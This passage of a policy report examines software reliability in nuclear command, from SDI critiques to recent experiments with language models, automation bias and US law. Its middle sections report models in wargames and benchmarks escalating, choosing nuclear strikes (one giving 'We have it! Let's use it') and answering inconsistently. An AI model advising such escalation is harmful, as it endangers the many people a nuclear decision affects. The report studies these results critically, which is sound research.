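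The most thorough review came from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. Congress had ordered a classified study with an unclassified version, and asked specifically about software. The agency concluded in 1988 that there was a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The Heritage report explains that the agency counted a 90 percent loss of performance as catastrophic, and used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously rather than more likely than not. Heritage complains that the press misread this, but the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) correctly reported only that the software "might" fail.

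File sizes in the online copy of the study's public edition, *SDI*, also suggest which subjects needed secrecy. The chapter on software is 282 kilobytes, while three chapters on countermeasures and on attacks against the system are about 6 kilobytes each, enough for little more than a notice. The most likely explanation is that officials let the agency publish its analysis of the software but not its analysis of how an enemy might defeat the defence.

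### Which objections needed inside knowledge

The table sorts the main objections by what someone had to know to judge them.

| Objection | What a critic had to know | Could another design answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can test the whole system in a real attack | Nothing secret | No |
| Nobody can repair the program during the battle | Missile flight times, which were public | No |
| The enemy chooses the decoys and tactics | Nothing secret for the principle, but intelligence for the size of the problem | In part |
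| The program is too long to get right | The design | Largely |
| One fault can bring down the whole system | The design | In part |
| An enemy can jam or destroy the links | Details of the equipment and of Soviet weapons, many of them secret | In part |
| The advisers lack the right skills and stand to profit | Who sat on the panel, which insiders knew best but was no military secret | Not a design question |

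The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar distinction in a comparison that Adams reproduces. It listed seven characteristics of dependable systems, all of which the telephone network had. SDI lacked five of them: extensive use, a predictable environment, minor consequences of failure, stable requirements and a well-understood predecessor. The agency marked the other two, a simple design and disciplined development, as "unknown". It could judge the first five before anyone had settled on a design, but not the last two.

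Some of the disagreement was about the goal of the defence rather than its software. Parnas took literally Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, while Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport group, thought any progress towards it would be a major accomplishment. Against 10,000 warheads, a defence that stopped 99.9 percent would let ten through and one that stopped 90 percent would let through a thousand, so neither would make nuclear weapons obsolete. But McCarthy noted that a defence need not be perfect to deter, and an attacker who can't predict how well it will work may decide not to try. Untestable software is less of a drawback for deterrence, since the attacker can't test it either.

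The Heritage Foundation's report adds that the United States relies on its nuclear arsenal even though it has never fired the whole arsenal to see whether it works. This is probably the defenders' best argument. It works against anyone who demands certainty from a defence that only adds to deterrence, but it fails if leaders would give up their own missiles, or take more risks in a crisis, because they believed the defence would protect them.

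### Borning and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, applied the same reasoning to systems that already existed. He worked with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American group that questioned the military's growing reliance on computers. CPSR had published a critique of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million Pentagon programme announced in 1983 to develop AI for robot vehicles, pilots' assistants and battle management. The head of the agency in charge replied publicly to the critique.

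Borning used open sources. For the false alarms of 1980 he relied mainly on the unclassified version of the senators' report. He follows it closely, except that he describes the faulty chip as producing random digits, while in the official account it produced twos. He learned which computers NORAD was using by asking its press office. Other claims have weaker support. He reports that on 5 October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and that NORAD's warning system announced a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. One of his references for this is a general 1962 book on computers. His paper is also not independent of Parnas's essays, because he cites Parnas and thanks him for his help.

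The moon story, if accurate, illustrates Borning's main argument. Nobody had thought about the moon when specifying what the system should do, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm. Borning sees such omissions as the lasting obstacle to reliable complex systems. Better programming methods reduce mistakes in carrying out a specification, but they can't reveal an event that nobody imagined when writing it. Ordinary use soon exposes a problem like the moon, but not problems that appear only when both sides' forces are on high alert, and nobody would create such a crisis as a test.

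Borning also showed that an outsider can find a gap in an expert's calculation without secret figures. The physicist Richard Garwin, a well-known defence consultant, had proposed that the United States be able to launch about 50 missiles on warning from satellites. The missiles would stay unarmed until they received a coded signal in flight, and Garwin calculated that random noise would almost never imitate the code. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it misleading, because it left out other things that could go wrong. The plan would drop the usual confirmation by a second kind of sensor, and Soviet leaders who saw 50 missiles coming would not know that they were unarmed.

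Borning wrote that much of the information on protecting command systems from nuclear effects was classified, as were any plans for retaliation after communications failed. He also wrote that he had been unable to find out whether Soviet warning systems had produced false alarms. The most famous one, Petrov's, had happened more than three years before Borning published. He thought an isolated computer error was probably not a primary risk of war, and worried more about errors that coincided with a crisis and with alerts on both sides.

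### Which arguments lasted

Parnas's related objections about testing and specifications have held up best. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, written long after SDI, takes a similar position on nuclear command. It recommends excluding AI and other technologies whose reliability cannot be assured, and using as little software as possible. This shows that Parnas's reasoning did not depend on orbiting weapons, though it doesn't prove him right.

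His other arguments hold up to varying degrees. Researchers have since proved the correctness of programs much longer than 500 lines, including the core of an operating system, though such proofs still require a specification of what the program should do. His criticism of rule-based AI does not apply directly to systems that learn from data, though these lack data on nuclear attacks. His complaint that nobody can predict when the program will fail still applies to many learning systems.

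SDI never produced the defence that Reagan described. The Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon turned to smaller threats, and the Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993. Money, politics and unfinished weapons would have been enough to stop the programme, so its end does not prove the critics' claim that the software was impossible. Later American interceptors have hit targets in tests, but they are meant for a few missiles, not thousands, so these tests do not prove SDI's supporters right either. Even if the United States had built the whole system, its software might have run for decades without anyone learning whether it could stop a large attack.

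## Experiments with public AI models and human subjects

Nobody can stage a nuclear attack to see how software and officers cope. Parnas raised this objection to SDI, and it still holds. Researchers instead prompt public language models to play national leaders, and they put volunteers through invented crises. Nobody needs a clearance to run or check these experiments, but it is much harder to tell which results would also hold for a real command system.

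### Language models as national leaders

An early experiment used five models that developers have since replaced. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a copy could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers told each copy that its decisions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention that it was in a simulation. Some countries wanted to overturn the world order and others to preserve it, so their goals could conflict even in the scenario the researchers called neutral. Of the other two scenarios, one began with an invasion and the other with a cyberattack.

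Nuclear use meant that a country chose to fire its nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, or about one strike per run for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched in 30 runs each, but 30 runs can't rule out occasional launches. A model that launched in one run out of ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of completing 30 runs without a launch. About 7 percent of the fifth model's actions were nuclear strikes, and it once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason. This model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

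All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Rivera and colleagues suspect that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they subside, and that the models learned from this, but they did not test the idea. They call the study a proof of concept and accept that other prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive.

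Two years later, Payne (2026) of King's College London ran a more elaborate game. In the 21 games of *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another and against copies of themselves. The models led two states loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides assessed the opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, described only in words. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

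His most striking figure is that "tactical nuclear use" occurred in 95 percent of games. The term normally means limited strikes on military targets, but the figure covers every action numbered 450 or higher, including two that are only threats.

| Option | Number | Does anyone fire at the enemy? | Counted as tactical use or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move tactical weapons forward | 175 | No | No |
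| Test or remote detonation | 250 | No | No |
| Threaten the opponent's forces | 350 | No | No |
| Strike a military target | 450 | Yes | Yes |
| Strike a base in the enemy's homeland | 575 | Yes | Yes |
| Several tactical strikes | 725 | Yes | Yes |
| Threaten major cities | 850 | No | Yes |
| Give a final warning | 950 | No | Yes |
| Attack the capital and population centres | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

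The overcount is probably small. Payne reports only three cases in which a side made one of these higher threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if that removed three games from the count, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent, would remain.

Accidents inflate the count by an unknown amount. After any nuclear-level choice, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher, so a model that chose only to move weapons forward could end up firing one. Accidents happened in 86 percent of games. Payne's totals seem to include them, since they list two all-out nuclear wars for GPT-5.2, which chose a lesser action both times. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

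The rules also rewarded escalation. The side with the higher-numbered action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. The rule for mutual destruction applied only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But a concession handed territory to the opponent, so a player trying to win had little reason to offer one. For the same reason, players had little incentive to back down after a nuclear strike. Payne found that they seldom did, in 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent, although he gives 18 percent elsewhere in the paper.

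Some of the prompts came close to recommending nuclear use. One contained the sentence "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." Another contained the claim that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Both prompts were for scenarios with a deadline, which complicates Payne's main finding about GPT-5.2. The model lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six out of eight with one. Payne attributes this to time pressure, but he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

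The prompts affected the players' style too. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it described its own unpredictability as a strategic asset. But he had profiled one of the two leaders as unpredictable and intuitive "with bravado", and Gemini repeated those words when it explained itself.

The outcomes depended on the models as well as the rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. The differences between models persisted whichever leader each model played. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that models differ, but poor evidence of how often any of them would recommend nuclear use under other rules.

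### The same questions without a game

In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked models single questions instead of running a game. They used 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations and asked each of eight models every version of every question five times. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which was already working on military decision software based on language models when Rivera and colleagues wrote. Scale AI therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, though the team has published its prompts and the models' answers for others to check.

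In about half the scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state on escalation and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

The gap between "under 2 percent" and Payne's 95 percent is partly arithmetic, because one study counts answers and the other counts games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which makes about 31 choices for the two players together. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be:

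*1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47 percent*

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't explain all of the remaining gap. In Payne's deadline games it reached 450 or higher every time. Those games lasted 11 turns on average, so with a 2 percent chance per turn it would have reached that level in only about one game in five. The prompts and rules presumably account for most of the difference. Claude's results varied even more between the studies. It reached 450 or higher in a larger share of its games than either rival, yet it never chose nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked. They tested a later version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so either the version or the set-up could explain the change.

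Jensen and colleagues also measured how consistent the answers were. They asked each model the same question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

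On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. The difference may reflect bias or a fair reading of each country's doctrine, and the study can't show which. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised a large nuclear strike as a possible response had less effect, significantly increasing the rate for three models by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

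This study's weakness is that nobody knows how people would answer the same questions. Experienced officials might also make nuclear threats in some of the scenarios, so a rate of 10 or 20 percent may not be unusually high. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with the scenario, but the simulation had no nuclear options.

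### People who take advice from software

In these experiments the model's choice is final. In a real command, somebody would read the model's advice and could reject it, so it matters how often people accept wrong advice. Automation bias makes them more likely to accept it, while algorithm aversion leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The people in this comparison group were 25 or younger and had some university education. Each participant saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each one belonged to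 their own side or the enemy. For most of the aircraft, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

To measure automation bias they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
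| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected the AI's correct answer, share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The bottom row is the most useful because it leaves out rounds in which the AI was right, since nobody could make this mistake in them. It also adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes toward AI and skill at the task.

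Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but they can't prove it. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right and the public got 52 percent, about what they would have got by guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this difference, and the gap between the groups remained. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The cadets were also all at an American military academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person still knows too little about AI for the three years to matter, but this is hard to check.

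The researchers told the cadets that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing" and that others were still in testing. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for the advisers described as tested, against 4.6 percent for the others. The authors take this as a sign of well-placed trust. That trust was sensible given what the cadets knew, but the advisers described as tested were wrong just as often as the others. A claim that software has passed its tests can therefore sway trained people even when the software is no better.

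The experiment probably understates automation bias in one respect, because its advisers were wrong half the time, while a real warning system might be right for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. The experiment also couldn't measure cases where people miss something because the software gives no alert, a mistake a warning officer could make too.

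Both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Some may have felt sure of their own answer, but Kahn and colleagues point to a real case in which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much, but training that only teaches officers to doubt machines could lead them to reject correct advice instead.

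### Why people might choose to automate

In other experiments, people decide how much to hand over to machines. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a crisis game with 580 players to see how the threat of hacking affects nuclear decisions. Most wargames are run only once, so nobody can tell whether the outcome came from the scenario or from the players. Schneider's team repeated theirs with different groups.

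Fear that an enemy might have hacked their systems gave players no immediate reason to strike first, but some chose to automate launch. Automation probably appealed to them because an automatic system can still retaliate if hackers or bombs cut leaders off from their forces, much as the designers of the Soviet Perimeter system intended. But it is a risky response to the fear of hacking, because a state or terrorist group might hack an automated launch system to start a war between its enemies, as an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, points out.

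The games concerned cyber operations in general, and AI was only one possible response. The players also never had to deal with the false alarms and maintenance failures of the system they chose. Their choices show that automation can look attractive in a crisis, but do not predict how many governments would adopt it.

In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz studied how members of the British parliament and the general public respond when an enemy makes automated nuclear threats. For one public sample, they recruited 800 people online in September 2023. All of them read a scenario involving Russia and answered questions about it. About half then read a nuclear threat backed by an automated system, and the rest read one without automation. As Payne summarises the results, automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A machine with fixed instructions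 removes the chance that a leader is bluffing and won't follow through.

Britain is a fairly demanding case because it could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. Surveying the public also makes sense, since leaders find it harder to back down when voters want them to stand firm. But the researchers could simply tell respondents that the Russian system was automatic. A real Russian government would have to convince the British government that the system existed, that it worked, and that nobody in Moscow could switch it off. Each claim is hard to prove without revealing secrets, so automation might give Russia a much smaller advantage in a real crisis than in the survey.

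### From the stand-in to the real system

No government says it plans to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states, out of nine, that have said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision, and Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let a model make it. On this view, a model's willingness to wage nuclear war in a text game has little practical importance.

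A model can affect a decision without making it, because staff may use it to summarise the intelligence and draft the options that a leader sees. Gemini's deliberate all-out war has little relevance to a tool that drafts memos. The rate of nuclear threats in Jensen and colleagues' study is more relevant, since a planner could easily paste a threat into a list of options.

The options offered can influence a decision. In the arms-control scenarios, models could only cooperate or refuse, and two of the eight refused about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers reran a few of these questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Some of the apparent hostility may therefore have come from the limited choice of answers. A short list of options from software can influence a president's decision in the same way.

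The effect of bad advice depends on both the software and the reader. As an illustration, if a tool wrongly recommended a nuclear threat in one crisis out of ten, readers who followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did would change their decision in about one crisis out of 120. Readers who behaved like the public sample would do so in about one out of 55. Estimating this effect therefore requires studying models to measure how often they give wrong advice and people to measure how often they follow it, though both rates would be different in a real command.

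Automation bias is the finding most likely to carry over. Researchers have observed it in medicine, aviation and military tasks, including among cadets with more training and knowledge of AI than their peers, so officers in a nuclear command post are probably prone to it too. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. It differed by a factor of two between two groups of young adults doing the same task, and a warning officer has years of practice, colleagues to consult and far more at stake. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study found that people's over-reliance on AI varied with their knowledge of it, so even a short training course could increase or reduce the effect.

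The instability of public language models should also carry over to classified systems, in a somewhat different form. Jensen and colleagues found it in all eight models, and other researchers have seen models change their decisions in military simulations when someone rewords a prompt or runs it again. Part of the instability comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer. If an engineer turned it down, the same prompt would nearly always produce the same answer. But no two crises produce the same prompt, and a slightly different wording of the same intelligence report could still lead to different advice. The consistent answers would only make that sensitivity harder to notice.

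A particular model's choices are the findings least likely to generalize. GPT-5.2 looked restrained or reckless depending on the scenario, and the two studies portray Claude differently. Payne also expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon. A military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and perhaps further training. Even the public models cited national policy without prompting. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers and found that a quarter of those given on China's behalf mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. A model given a country's actual war plans might behave quite differently, for better or worse. None of the results for language models apply to rule-based warning software.

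Tests of public AI models can't establish whether a military tool is safe or dangerous, but they can show what to test it for, such as whether its advice changes when someone rewords a report, adds a deadline or swaps the names of two countries. Anyone with access to the tool could run those tests in an afternoon, using questions that outsiders have already published.

Researchers could also make the stand-ins more realistic without classified access. The obvious next experiment would give people a language model's advice during a simulated nuclear crisis, with errors planted in some of it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that governments and funders should pay for far more of this kind of work. Cost is probably the main obstacle. If one group of teams followed a wrong recommendation 18 percent of the time and another, better-trained group did so 8 percent of the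 time, as in the aircraft task, researchers would need about 180 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Schneider's 580 players, in teams of four, would make only 145 teams altogether.

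## Questions that need access, and how open work reaches those who have it

Outsiders can publish tests for a military AI tool, but someone with access has to run them. That person must know the tests exist and think they are worth running, so open work depends on reaching people inside the government.

### What outsiders cannot find out

Five kinds of fact stay out of reach, however carefully an outsider reads the open record.

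| Question | Why public evidence falls short | What outsiders can do without the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI tools run in which parts of nuclear command? | Budgets and contracts name products, but seldom say where they run | Work out how the danger would differ from one part to another |
| How often do the tools fail? | Officials can classify current error rates | Calculate which error rates would change a decision |
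| How do they perform on operational data, with real crews? | The data, the screens and the crews' procedures are secret | Test public models and volunteers |
| Which systems share data, software or links? | Published diagrams show functions, not wiring | Calculate what a shared failure would do |
| What do intelligence agencies know about rivals' systems? | Agencies protect their sources, and rivals hide their systems | Compare official statements and ask governments to explain them |

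The connections between systems are probably the hardest to guess. Sylvia Mishra, who directs nuclear policy work at the Institute for Security and Technology, says in the institute's *Q&A* (2025) that US nuclear command has about 204 systems. That many systems can form 20,706 pairs. Most of those pairs presumably aren't connected, but even a complete list of the AI tools in use wouldn't show which ones are.

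Mishra also says there is "little understanding of how exactly adversaries are integrating AI". She can speak only for the open literature, and intelligence agencies may know more. But they would have to learn what software does inside a system that its owner hides and how often that software fails, and even the owner may not know the failure rate.

A clearance doesn't guarantee an answer to the other questions. Until June 1980, NORAD kept no record of how often its equipment produced false data, and the 2020 edition of STRATCOM's testing instruction had no measures designed for AI. An official who asks for a tool's error rate may find that nobody has measured it. In that case outsiders lose little by lacking a clearance, and they can help by arguing that someone should measure it.

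### Who can run the tests

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* shows how the work could be divided. A fellow in a six-month, part-time programme that helps people turn policy ideas into practice wrote it. The memo proposes that STRATCOM, the Pentagon's policy offices, its research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US warheads, write a standard method for judging AI in nuclear systems. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it.

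The memo focuses on three types of failure drawn from published guidance by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government standards body, and proposes a test for each.

| Failure | Proposed test | What can be done in public | What needs access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software confidently states something false | Measure how often this happens under many realistic conditions | Design the measure and try it on public models | Operational data, which may include "highly sensitive military information" |
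| People rely on the software too much | Watch operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure | Run the same experiment on volunteers | Serving crews with their own screens and procedures |
| An attacker corrupts or deceives the software | Simulate attacks on the software and its operators | Describe the general types of attack | The installed system, and the results, which would show where it is weak |

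A calculation with invented numbers shows why the operational data matter so much. Suppose a tool that summarises sensor reports gets 1 percent of clear reports wrong and 10 percent of garbled ones. If 5 percent of the reports in a public test are garbled, the overall error rate is:

*0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%*

If 60 percent are garbled in a real crisis, because equipment is damaged or an enemy is jamming it, the rate becomes:

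*0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 10% = 6.4%*

The software is the same in both cases, and the outsider has measured both of its weaknesses correctly. The outsider's estimate is still too low by a factor of more than four, because the outsider doesn't know what mixture of reports the tool would receive. A cleared tester would know the peacetime mixture but would have to guess at the wartime one.

Outsiders can point out gaps in the list of failures without any access. The list leans heavily towards generative AI, which can make up text, whereas a program that classifies missile tracks can fail by misclassifying one. Each of the three tests also examines only one tool and its operators, so software could pass all three and still make two warning sensors that depend on it fail together. The memo acknowledges that its list isn't exhaustive. It also cites General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM,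 who told a conference in 2024 that research needed to map the cascading risks AI could bring into nuclear decisions. Those risks are closer to the problem of shared software than anything the three tests examine.

There is also no standard for how many false statements are too many for a tool that briefs a president. Someone has to set one, and it depends on what the alternative is and how much risk is acceptable. Outsiders can debate this before anyone runs a test. It may be better if they do, because people who have seen the results and want the tool will be tempted to choose a standard it just meets.

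The memo recommends that DARPA and the chief AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Pentagon and the Energy Department settle military requirements for nuclear weapons. It argues that the council has no members who specialise in AI. Anyone can judge this proposal from the published membership, but only people who attend the council's meetings know whether it already gets good advice on AI from elsewhere.

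### When the questions are secret too

NNSA also tests AI models for a different danger, that they might help someone build a nuclear weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency leads some aspects of the government's safety testing of advanced models, with a focus on nuclear and radiological risk. Anyone can use these models, but the tests are restricted.

To find out whether a model gives dangerous help with nuclear weapon design, a tester has to ask about the steps that are hard to get right and recognise a correct answer. A bomb-maker could use a list of those questions to decide what to work on, and the answers may be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The AI company's staff mostly can't judge the model's answers, because they don't know which are right and the Act forbids the people who know from telling them.

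Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has worked with NNSA on this since 2024. NNSA's specialists questioned Claude in a secure setting. NNSA also supplied indicators of nuclear risk, which Anthropic used to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests. Outsiders can't easily interpret that figure because they can't check whether the test conversations resembled what a capable weapon designer would ask.

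This arrangement makes sense for weapon design, where the public has little need for the details and a published test could do real harm, but it would be a poor model for AI in nuclear command. An enemy could learn almost as much from a psychology journal as from an experiment on whether tired officers accept bad advice, so keeping the method secret would mainly stop other researchers from finding mistakes in it. Officials could publish the method and keep the operational data and the results secret.

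### Studies the government asked for

The influence of open work on governments is easy to overstate. When a think tank publishes a recommendation and an official later does something similar, the think tank may claim influence in its next grant application. Better evidence would be an official document that cites the work, or a draft that shows whose wording was kept.

The US State Department paid for two studies of AI in nuclear command, published in 2023 by the Institute for Security and Technology and the European Leadership Network. The first covered measures that rival states could take to reduce the risks, and the second covered how the five major nuclear powers approached the subject. The funding shows that someone in the department wanted outside analysis, but not that anyone acted on it. The United States had already promised human control in 2022, so neither published study can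 have caused that promise. Biden and Xi issued their statement in November 2024, after the studies came out, but its short text doesn't mention any study, and the diplomats could have worked from the 2022 promise.

The clearest effect was on the researchers. Alice Saltini, who wrote the European study, later co-wrote the institute's 2025 primer on NC3. Official money can therefore build expertise that stays in the open, whether or not the office that paid uses the result. However, government funding also brings researchers under the executive order on classification.

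### The fail-safe review

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, urged the nuclear powers to carry out "fail-safe" reviews, in which each state would examine its own weapons, warning systems and command links for ways an accident, a false warning or a cyberattack could lead to nuclear use. The Pentagon had set a precedent in 1990 by creating an independent commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to look for similar weaknesses.

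Congress then required a new independent review in the defence act for 2022, so the immediate cause of the Pentagon's review is on the public record. The nonprofit's influence is less certain but quite plausible, because the law required nearly the same review that the nonprofit had proposed and used the Kirkpatrick commission as its precedent.

The campaign's leading figures, though, were Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary. They knew the system from the inside and knew whom to contact, so this was not a success for uncleared outsiders. Little about the review's findings is public, so outsiders can see that the idea reached the Pentagon but can't tell whether anyone changed a procedure because of it.

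### What Congress has written into law

Three years later, Congress addressed AI directly in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law in December 2024. One half of the section gives the non-binding "sense of Congress" that AI could improve planning and the security of warning networks, but must not make the most critical systems easier to compromise. The other half declares a policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

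Section 1638 covers less than the executive branch had already promised. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept humans in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, while section 1638 mentions only execution. Herbert Lin imagines a chain in which software assesses an attack alone and sends the president a single recommendation. This would be hard to reconcile with the review but would not conflict with section 1638. The section also contains no definition, test, reporting duty or penalty.

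In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode reports that it led a coalition of experts and "helped develop key aspects" of the section on AI and nuclear weapons with staff of both armed services committees. This is better evidence of influence than timing alone, because the claim is specific and the staff could contradict it, but Encode has an interest in looking effective. It also overstates the result by writing that the measure "ensures" human control, when the law only states what AI should not do.

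The next year's act seems to have added little. It has a subtitle on AI (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), but the Federation of American Scientists' overview of notable nuclear provisions, *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, lists no rule on AI in nuclear command. The proposals for 2027 go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the main ones, and the table compares them with existing law.

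| Text | Stage reached by mid-November 2026 | Main provision | Would it allow Lin's chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Law since December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out the president's decision | Yes |
| Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | Approved in committee, but not debated by the full Senate | No AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Probably, if "decision" means only the president's final choice |
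| House defence bill for 2027 | Passed by the House | The Pentagon must update its own directive on autonomous systems and military AI | Depends on what the Pentagon writes |
| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill | Introduced in June 2026 | No AI in nuclear targeting | Perhaps not, if the software's recommendation includes targets |

The Senate committee's bill would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving military AI. This could matter more to researchers than the bill's ban, which got more press attention. The ban would be the first binding one, but it mostly forbids something that no government says it wants to do. If the repository covered nuclear command, it would provide the kind of record that NORAD lacked before 1980. Outsiders might never see the entries, though auditors could.

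The bill would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. According to Liang, the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The office's access to classified data would be of limited use without the staff to run the tests.

In November it was still unclear whether any of this would become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 17 November, reports that a Senate vote to open debate failed in July by 50 to 46, and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise with the House. The bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate committee's AI provisions, is in line to chair that committee, so the ban could come back even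 if it fails this time.

Open research on nuclear command may have contributed to the proposals, but another cause of the recent push is better documented. Liang attributes the push to unease about the Trump administration's changes to military AI policy, especially its dispute with Anthropic over safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A bipartisan group had already sought the nuclear launch ban in 2023. The ban reached the committee's bill when the Anthropic dispute, which was not about nuclear launch, made senators want a law on military AI.

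### Teaching the people who already have access

A different approach is to teach AI to people who already work on nuclear policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator*, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gives mid-career professionals practical experience of how AI tools are built and tested. The institute chose 26 people from more than 100 applicants for the first group. *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that they came from the armed forces, civilian agencies, the national laboratories and elsewhere. *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (Mishra, 2026) describes the five days they spent in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2026.

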